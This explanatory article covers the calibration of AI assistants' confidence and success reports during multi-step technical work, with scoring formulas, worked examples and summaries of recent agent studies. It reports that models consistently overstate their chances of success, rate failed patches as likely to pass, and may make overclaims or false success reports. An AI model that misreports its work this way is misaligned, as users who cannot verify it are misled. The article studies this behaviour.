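# How accurately AI assistants state their confidence and report success during multi-step technical help

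## What does it mean for an assistant's confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Measures of calibration go back at least to 1950, when Glenn Brier published a score for weather forecasts. Researchers now apply them to AI assistants, which are built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next). Besides conversing, some assistants, known as agents, run commands and edit files over many steps.

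People who ask an assistant for technical help often cannot judge the work themselves, so they rely on what the assistant says about it. Developers rarely publish figures on how reliable those statements are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

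### Four kinds of statement

In an invented session, a woman's nightly backup has not run since she updated her computer, and she asks an agent to look into it. The agent writes that the backup program has lost permission to write to her external drive, and that restoring the permission will fix the problem. It runs a command and reports that the backup is working again. Without being asked for a figure, it adds that tonight's backup has a 95% chance of completing.

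"Restoring the permission will fix the problem" is a success forecast, a statement about a result nobody knows yet. It is true if the backups run once the permission is restored. The user finds out when the backup runs that night, or within minutes if she starts one by hand.

The agent stated as fact that a lost permission had stopped the backups, but this is a diagnosis, which is harder to check. A backup that runs afterwards doesn't prove it, because the agent's command may also have restarted the backup program, and the restart may have fixed the problem. To be sure, she would have to remove the permission again and see whether the backups stop. Few people do that after a repair, so a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed until the same fault comes back.

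"The backup is working again" is a completion claim. It means that the agent did the work and that the backup now runs. Because the claim concerns the present, the user can test it immediately. She can check the first part in the agent's record of commands and the second on the computer itself. If the backup doesn't run, the claim is a false success. If the record shows that the agent didn't do the work, the claim is an overclaim, even if the backup runs.

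The 95% is an unrequested probability estimate, and one night's result can't prove it right or wrong. If tonight's backup fails, that alone doesn't show the estimate was bad, because even a perfect forecaster's 95% predictions fail one time in twenty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, and one user in one session seldom sees a large enough set. Repeated failures are some evidence that the estimates are too high. If the attempts were independent, two 95% predictions in a row would both fail only once in 400 pairs, but two fixes based on the same mistaken diagnosis are not independent.

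### Scoring a set of predictions

The standard measures need two numbers for each attempt $i$: the stated probability of success $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$E[\,y \mid \text{stated probability} = p\,] = p$$

Calibration is separate from skill at the task. An assistant that always states 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always states 5% confidence and succeeds 5% of the time.

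Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, the formula that Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, apply to coding tasks:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) calculate the same difference in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. In their most extreme case, the estimated chance of success before work began averaged 99%, but 22% of the attempts succeeded.

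An average can hide errors that cancel. Suppose an assistant gives half its fixes a 90% chance and half of those work, and gives the other half a 50% chance and 90% of those work. Its overconfidence is zero, yet every number it stated was off by 40 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by stated probability, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

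$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{average confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example just given, ECE is 0.40. ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are set, and a forecaster can get an ECE close to zero by always stating the overall success rate.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

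The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, and lower is better. The first term comes from the unpredictability of the outcome, and the second is the penalty for stating a probability other than $q$. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses this score to train agents.

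None of this says whether the assistant gives higher numbers to the fixes that work. That ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one successful attempt and one failed attempt at random. AUROC is the chance that the successful one had the higher stated probability, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}})$$

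A value of 0.5 means the forecasts do no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The value depends only on the order of the forecasts, so adding ten points to every one doesn't change it.

### Ten fixes at 80%

Suppose an assistant proposes ten fixes, gives each an 80% chance of working, and three work. Its overconfidence is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Each success contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier score and each failure contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.46. Bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because if each fix independently had an 80% chance of working, three or fewer of the ten would work only about one time in 1,200.

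Suppose the assistant had said 30% each time. The Brier score falls to 0.21, the overconfidence disappears, and the forecast is calibrated. But the user still can't tell which fix to try first. Every good fix ties with every bad one, so AUROC is 0.5 for both forecasts. The table adds two forecasts for the same ten fixes, with ECE computed over ten equal bins.

| Forecast for the ten fixes (three work) | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
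|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every fix | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 30% for every fix | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 75% for four fixes, including the three that work; 0% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| 99% for the three that work; 95% for the rest | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The last forecast ranks the fixes perfectly, but it is the worst of the four as a set of probabilities. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration. Which measure is more useful depends on the decision, though. A good ranking helps someone who has ten candidate fixes and one afternoon to try them, while someone deciding whether to copy her files before a single risky repair needs an accurate probability.

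The 30% row is also a reason to be cautious about reported improvements. One standard precaution is the Brier skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a constant forecast at the historical average. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study code completion. The 80% assistant gets 1 − 0.46/0.21, or about −1.2, which is much worse than repeating the average. In Hathidara's training runs on a small open model playing a text-based household game, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but average stated confidence also dropped towards the low success rate. Hathidara attributes much of the gain to the agent learning that rate, and uses AUROC as evidence of discrimination.

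### From one step to a whole repair

Most repairs take several steps, and a probability can refer to one step or to the whole repair. If a repair needs five steps and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole repair has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). An assistant could be calibrated about each step and still leave the user far too hopeful about the whole repair. Kaddour and colleagues therefore define their target as the probability that the entire attempt succeeds, given what the agent has seen so far.

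The general formula is $p^t$ for $t$ steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at the seventh step, compared with the sixty-ninth if each step has a 99% chance. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same compounding in agents that handle short tasks reliably but fail nearly every long one, though the length at which they break down varies widely between domains.

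The formula assumes that steps are independent, that each is equally reliable, and that the agent never repairs its own mistakes. Without independence, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time could all succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. The assumption of equal reliability failed when Sinha and colleagues had language models look up numbers and keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in the main comparison fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and errors planted in the history made further errors more likely, except in models that reason at length before answering. A real agent may, however, notice and correct its mistakes.

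Researchers disagree about how an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a longer task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, but later analyses, including one of Ord's own, concluded that the risk falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that plotting success rates against task length cannot show which is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao's reanalysis of such runs found some evidence against a falling risk in an older set of results, but in the newer set the result depends on how the human times were obtained. So 59% is only a reasonable first guess at an agent's chance of completing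 five steps that each have a 90% chance of success.

"One of these three fixes will work" is a different claim from "this fix will work". If each of three fixes independently has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A user who hears "about 80%" and applies it to the first fix will think that fix is twice as likely to work as it is. The chance that all three work is 0.4³, about 6%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses this kind of all-success probability, $p^k$ for $k$ independent runs that each succeed with probability $p$, to measure whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task.

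In troubleshooting, a fault often has a single cause, and each suggested fix treats a different possible cause. At most one fix can then work, so the fixes' probabilities of working cannot add up to more than 100%. An assistant that gives each of three such fixes an 80% chance has contradicted itself, even before anyone tries them.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The 95% in the invented session is verbalized confidence, a number that the model writes as part of its text. Researchers can also compute a confidence from the probabilities with which the model generates each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A common version is the geometric mean over the $k$ tokens of an answer:

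$$\text{token confidence} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(\text{token}_j \mid \text{preceding text})\Bigr)$$

The result measures how predictable the wording was, which only loosely indicates how likely the answer is to be right. Koohestani and colleagues note that in code a low value may just mean that several correct versions were available. A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with others.

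A model's stated confidence can diverge from other signals of whether it will succeed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined the internal activations of three small open models and found one pattern that tracked how often the model answered correctly and another, almost unrelated, that tracked its stated confidence. In Hathidara's experiments, a measure of how undecided the model was between next tokens predicted an agent's success with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 before any training, compared with 0.46 to 0.58 for the agent's stated confidence.

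Token probabilities are not necessarily a more reliable measure of a model's confidence than what it states, because they also depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only that preceding text when they read off the token probabilities. Average token confidence rose from 0.15 to 0.73, and its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76, while stated confidence stayed at 0.70. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether token or stated confidence ranked answers better. All of these are fairly small open models, mostly answering quiz questions or playing text games, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to the leading commercial assistants. A person asking for help normally sees only the text, so the confidence expressed there needs to be calibrated.

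### Why the evidence comes from software

A calibration score needs an outcome for every attempt, and outcomes are easy to get in programming. A researcher asks the agent for a probability of success, lets it write its fix, and runs tests that pass or fail. Barkan and colleagues did this with 1,140 short Python tasks, and with 500 longer repairs on which they asked for a new estimate after every tool call. However, a fix can pass the tests and still break something that nobody thought to check. Koohestani and colleagues instead scored confidence against how much of a suggestion developers kept, which measures acceptance more than correctness.

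A home printer or an office mail account has no test suite to show whether a repair worked. If the fault returns a week later, or the user gives up and buys a new printer, nobody records the result next to the assistant's forecast. The formulas also apply to these repairs, but we can't infer an assistant's success rate or overconfidence on printers from measurements on code.

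## Can an assistant predict whether its own fix will work?

When researchers ask an AI assistant how likely it is to complete a programming task, its estimate is usually too high, though it tends to be slightly higher for tasks the assistant goes on to complete. Researchers have also asked for estimates before, during and after an attempt. In most of the models they tested, the later estimates were no better than the first, even though an assistant that has read the files and tried a few commands has more to go on than one that has read only the request.

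### Before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems, told them not to solve the problems yet, and asked how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The models then wrote the code in separate sessions. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most were still better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them.

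More capable models were not always better forecasters. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models within each family by their scores on general benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up, and AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The Claude models also had more room to improve, since most of them ranked the problems less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

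The models had to answer without reasoning first. A model that reasons at length could solve a short problem before giving a probability, which would then be an assessment of finished work instead of a prediction. Many people now use assistants with reasoning on, so the experiment measured a quicker judgement than these users would get.

Newer models have since replaced all of the ones in that test. The closest repeat is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026). Its command-line tasks include configuring systems and managing services as well as writing code, so they are closer to technical support than single Python functions are. It tested GLM-5.2, which is among the strongest models whose weights anyone can download, and two models small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model made its forecast after reading only the task description. It also attempted every task 32 times,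 which gives a much better estimate of its real chance of success than a single attempt would.

| Model | Success rate, easier set (100 tasks) | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder set (89 tasks) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On one task in the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B failed every time. A user who saw only the two forecasts could not have told which model to trust. Qwen3.5-9B could identify some hard tasks, though, such as one where it predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

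GLM-5.2's forecasts were better than the others' but still not very good as probabilities. Their Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. GLM-5.2 would have scored slightly better, about 0.20, by forecasting its average success rate of 73% before every task. The two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, and would have scored about 0.25 by forecasting their averages. However, an assistant has to know its average to do this, and all three misjudged theirs by at least 13 points.

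All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a stronger version of this pattern in 11 models answering reasoning questions. The models were overconfident on average, more so on hard questions, and underconfident on the easiest. This happens whenever forecasts vary less than the real chances of success. Suppose an assistant forecasts 85% for an easy fault it has a 95% chance of fixing, and 65% for a hard one it has a 30% chance of fixing. Its forecast is ten points too low for the easy fault and 35 points too high for the hard one. If repairs follow the same pattern, forecasts are least accurate for the faults that are hardest to fix.

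### While the agent is working

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecasts to improve as it learned more about a task. To test this, they gave agents 499 reported problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per problem. It had to estimate its chance of resolving the problem after every call and once more after submitting its fix. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than success. They tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 twice because it ran both with and without reasoning.

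All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less so. The models that reasoned at length were no better than the others at calibration or at telling success from failure.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues traced this to confidence rising quickly on tasks the agent would solve and slowly on tasks it would fail. In a hypothetical case, an agent starts near 60% confidence on every task. After ten calls, it might be at 85% on the tasks it will solve and 65% on the rest, so its forecasts separate the two groups well. By the fortieth call, it is at 90% on both, and its forecasts no longer separate them. For such an agent, a quick early rise in confidence would be a better sign of success than high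 confidence late in the task.

OpenAI's models did better on this measure. Their AUROC improved as they worked, except for GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the final estimate was significantly better than the first at telling success from failure.

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the average task needs changes to 107 lines across about four files. For each attempt, they asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely the attempt was to succeed. It could read files but could not run code or change anything. They gave it the task description and the project's files before the attempt, the record of the work so far at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, and the finished patch (the set of code changes) at the end.

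The table gives the second agent's average estimate at each stage, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success rate | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) |

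Between the first and last checks during the work, the estimate fell for 71% of the GPT attempts and 97% of the Claude attempts. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The growing doubt did little to distinguish failing attempts from successful ones, as average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points throughout. Claude's estimates fell further on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on attempts that failed (38 points).

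The average estimates did move closer to the actual success rates. GPT's overconfidence shrank from 32 points to 12, and by the last check Claude's average estimate was ten points too low. But if every estimate falls by a similar amount, calibration improves while the estimates still don't help anyone decide which attempt to stop. Gemini may be an exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. However, only 22 of its attempts succeeded, so a standard approximation gives the 0.64 a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.78.

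### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which had chosen the approach and could still change course if that approach failed. Kaddour and colleagues asked an agent reading someone else's unfinished work, and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for signs of confusion. A half-finished attempt is full of dead ends and untested ideas, so a reader looking for problems will find some even in an attempt that will succeed.

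The two studies also handled the end of the work differently. When an agent submitted its fix early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so the later steps on their graphs include more and more fixes that the agent already considered finished. Kaddour and colleagues made their last mid-task check when a quarter of the work remained. Their figures suggest how much the timing can matter. The second agent gave Claude's attempts an average 17% chance of success at that check and 61% once it saw the finished patches. The last quarter of the work may justify some of that rise, but only 27% of the attempts succeeded.

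The tasks and models were different too. SWE-bench Pro is the harder benchmark, and the Claude models whose confidence rose were Sonnet models, while the one whose estimates fell was Opus 4.5. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require asking the working agent and a second agent about the same attempts at the same moments. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a comparison or rerun either step-by-step experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Barkan and colleagues' design is closer to an ordinary session, in which the user hears from the agent doing the repair.

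Both experiments share a further difficulty, which Hathidara describes. An agent's forecasts can get a good AUROC because its confidence is lower on tasks that are hard for it, or because its confidence falls when the current attempt is going wrong. One attempt per task isn't enough to separate these explanations. Hathidara therefore ran a small game-playing agent several times on the same task and compared its confidence in successful and failed attempts. After training, the agent could identify from the first step many of the tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

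The length of an attempt can also make forecasts look better than they are. Successful attempts tend to end sooner, so a late step is more likely to come from a failed attempt. In Hathidara's recorded games, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. Once Hathidara removed the effect of both, an untrained agent's confidence predicted the outcome about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.53.

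Someone deciding whether to start a repair wants to know whether this kind of fault is usually too hard for the assistant. Once the repair is under way, she needs the assistant to recognise when its attempt is failing, so that she can decide whether to let it continue or stop it before it changes anything else.

### After the work is finished

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the models' estimates were no more accurate after they reviewed a finished fix than before they attempted it, although reviewing a fix ought to be easier than predicting one. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) before the attempt and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) after it. Claude's was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) before and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) after, and Gemini's was 0.53 before and 0.51 after.

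The forecast made with less information did better for all three models, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be luck. With only a hundred tasks, a modest benefit from seeing the patch can't be ruled out. The overconfidence is clear, though, because the estimates exceeded the results by 34 to 55 points, far more than chance could produce.

Confidence in a fix that failed was also much more common than serious doubt about a fix that worked. Across all the models and methods in the experiment, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%.

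Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewing agent from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent doing the work would have to know the exact name of an internal option. After seeing the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The reviewer's estimates fell when the researchers told it to search for bugs first.

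This reviewer could not run anything. An agent in a real session can often run the program it has just repaired, which is a much better check than reading the code. The agents that Barkan and colleagues tested could run commands, and several of the Sonnet models became better at telling success from failure when they reviewed the fix they had submitted. They had become worse at this during the work, however, and none ended up significantly better than when it started.

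A complete record of the work seems to help more than the patch alone. Suvarna and colleagues gave their models records of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each task and had them score each attempt separately. On the easier set, the attempt that GLM-5.2 scored highest had passed 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect one. On the harder set, the figures were 44%, 22% and 56%. The two small models also beat random choice, though by less.

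Command-line records contain error messages and test output, which may explain why these models did better than the reviewers who saw only a patch. Having 32 attempts to choose from also increases the benefit of a weak ability to rank them. A model that can rank attempts may still misjudge whether a particular one worked. On one task in the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had passed. Most users have only one attempt, so they depend on the model's rating of that attempt.

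A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models, which agreed before the attempts began on whether the fix would pass in 87% of tasks. An estimate above 50% counted as a prediction of success. Only 13% of the shared predictions were right. The models agreed so often because they were nearly always optimistic. In a smaller test, reviewers were also overconfident about patches that a different model had written, so favouritism towards a model's own work cannot fully explain the overconfidence.

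Newer models may have less room to overrate their finished work on tasks they do better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes preliminary studies in which agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch. Opus 4.8's versions passed 65% of the tests on average, and Opus 5 later scored 97% on tasks of the same kind. An agent whose work scores that high cannot overrate it by much, so the 34-point gap measured for Opus 4.5 may not apply to newer models on such tasks.

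### How people compare

*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, by Bittel, describes a 2025 experiment in which Trent Cash and colleagues gave people and four chatbots the same tasks: answering trivia questions, predicting football results and Academy Award winners, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both the people and the chatbots predicted higher scores than they got.

People and chatbots differed when the researchers asked them afterwards how well they had done. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and then guess that they got about 16. They are still too optimistic, but less than before. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14.

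Barkan and colleagues cite a result from the same experiment that is more favorable to the models. Both before and after answering, the models distinguished the questions they got right from the ones they got wrong at least as well as people did. People were clearly better at revising their overall estimate after the attempt. This may be partly because they experienced doing the task, since a person who has just struggled with twenty sketches usually knows it.

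Trivia and sketches are very different from technical repairs. Barkan and colleagues did not test human forecasters on the tasks in their study, because paying programmers to do them would have cost too much. It is therefore unclear whether a human technician who says "this should fix it" is right more often than an assistant that says the same.

### How long will the fix take?

Assistants also forecast how long their work will take, and they usually overestimate. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Their estimates rose somewhat with the real durations, with correlations of 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for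 GPT-4o. Two small open models showed no significant correlation.

Garikaparthi tested whether the models could at least tell which of two tasks would take longer, using 26 difficult pairs. In 11 of them, the task labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of those 11, which suggests that it was judging duration by apparent difficulty. But the test was severe, because anyone who judges by difficulty will get such pairs wrong, and some of the gaps were tiny (two tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds).

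A model cannot directly measure its own speed. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one machine and twenty on another, and nothing in the conversation indicates which machine the model is running on. Its training text, however, contains many statements about how long such work takes people.

On six longer tasks, in which an agent used tools to do things like debug a project or build a web page, the estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko have since tested newer agents on 222 tasks of this kind from 18 benchmarks, including programming, computer use and research. They asked Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how many minutes each task would take. In separate sessions, the agents did the tasks with no time limit.

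| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

The typical error counts both overestimates and underestimates. A forecast of 30 minutes for a ten-minute job and one of ten minutes for a 30-minute job are both wrong by a factor of three. Fable 5.1's medians of 15 and 13 minutes make it look more accurate than it was, because many of its overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the medians.

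As with success forecasts, an agent can get the average right and still be unable to tell one task from another. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko check for this by fitting a line to the logarithms of the forecast $\widehat{T}$ and the actual time $T$:

$$\log \widehat{T} = \alpha + \beta \log T + \varepsilon$$

A slope $\beta$ of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to the actual time, while a slope of 0 means that the agent in effect gives the same forecast for long and short jobs. The term $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. On the 222 tasks, the slope was 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so all three distinguished long jobs from short ones. Sol's main problem was that it consistently forecast about three times the actual time, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three.

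Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did much worse in a preliminary test on the program-rebuilding tasks. They forecast roughly an hour and a half for almost every task, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus 4.8 still looked well calibrated, because its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs happened to average 85. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes, and its runs averaged 17.5. The main test used different tasks, so its higher slopes do not prove that the newer models are better forecasters.

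In another preliminary test, Opus 5 and Sol made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the program's documentation, and then after trying things out in a test environment. Neither became consistently more accurate with the extra information, though Sol's forecasts got longer.

Agents are better at saying how long a finished job took, provided they can see the record. With its session in view, Sol was typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol was typically off by a factor of more than five, and Fable 5.1 and Astra by a factor of about 2.6. The agents had been working out the answer from the clock times in the record.

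These forecasts estimate how long an agent will work before it stops, whether or not it has succeeded. An agent that predicts 15 minutes may well stop after ten without fixing the fault. The user's wait also includes any further attempts, and none of these experiments measured how well an agent can predict that total.

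## What happens to its confidence and its approach after a fix fails?

A failed fix is evidence about the fault, so it should affect what an assistant tries next and how confident it is in the next fix. Whether that confidence should rise or fall depends on how likely each remaining cause is.

### What the next forecast should be

Suppose the cause of a fault has a 50% chance of being A, 30% of being B, 10% of being C and 10% of being something else. A, B and C each have their own fix, which works 90% of the time if that is the cause and never otherwise. The fix for A then has a 45% chance of working (0.5 × 0.9).

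If fix A fails, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. Multiply each cause's probability by the chance that fix A would fail if that were the cause, then divide by the total. Fix A fails 10% of the time if A is the cause and always fails otherwise, so

$$P(A \mid \text{fix A failed}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} \approx 0.09$$

The table repeats this after each failure.

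| Cause | At the start | After fix A fails | After A and B fail | After all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9% | 18% | 26% |
| B | 30% | 55% | 11% | 16% |
| C | 10% | 18% | 36% | 5% |
| Something else | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| Chance for the best next fix | 45% (A) | 49% (B) | 32% (C) | 24% (A again) |

After the first fix fails, confidence in the next one should rise slightly, because B is now a little more likely to be the cause than A was at the start. An assistant that sounds a little surer about its second fix therefore isn't necessarily overconfident. Confidence should then fall as the likely causes run out. An assistant that states a 90% chance of success before each fix is overconfident every time, and by the third fix its estimate is 58 points too high.

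Retrying fix A right after it fails has an 8% chance of working, compared with 49% for fix B. Even the 8% assumes the first try failed through bad luck, such as an interrupted download. If it failed for a reason that still applies, the retry will fail too. After three failures, the cause is more likely than not missing from the list, and reading a log is probably more useful than trying another fix.

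This depends on initially giving an unlisted cause a high enough probability. Suppose an assistant starts with 60%, 30% and 9% for the three causes and only 1% for something else. After three failures, the same arithmetic makes A 55% likely and an unlisted cause 9% likely. The assistant has updated correctly, but it will go back to fix A because it initially gave an unlisted cause almost no chance.

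### Nine paid tasks in a row

Barkan and colleagues followed agents' confidence through single attempts and also tested whether models lower their forecasts after failing at similar tasks. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to write one short Python function. The model earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. It stated its chance of success before accepting or declining each contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code and then learned the result and its total profit. The full history stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign that it had been overconfident.

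To set the success rate at 50%, the researchers used only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed. They built 512 sequences of nine tasks, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks (2⁹ = 512). For two models that came out later, they replaced some of the tasks. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that could perfectly tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

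Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's forecasts barely changed, it kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting contracts only about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Opus 4, a larger Claude model, learned less than any of the Sonnets. The successful models gained mostly by accepting fewer contracts. Their AUROC improved only slightly, so they had not become much better at choosing which contracts to accept.

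Each contract would gain or lose a dollar, so a model maximizing its average profit would accept any contract it thought it was more likely than not to complete. The models accepted contracts only at higher estimated odds, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. The results would look the same if the models' choices took their failures into account more fully than their stated estimates did. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate was closer to its real success rate than its forecasts were.

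In a troubleshooting session, unlike in this experiment, the fault stays the same between attempts. Each contract was a new task, and every order of outcomes appeared once, so the model could learn about the overall success rate from a failure but nothing specific about the next task. A model can learn much more from a failed fix about the fault that remains. The models in the experiment also had to answer without reasoning first. To test this directly, researchers would have a model work on one fault and estimate the probability of success before each successive fix. The main experiments on repeated repair have measured how often later attempts work but have not collected forecasts.

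### Why later attempts succeed less often

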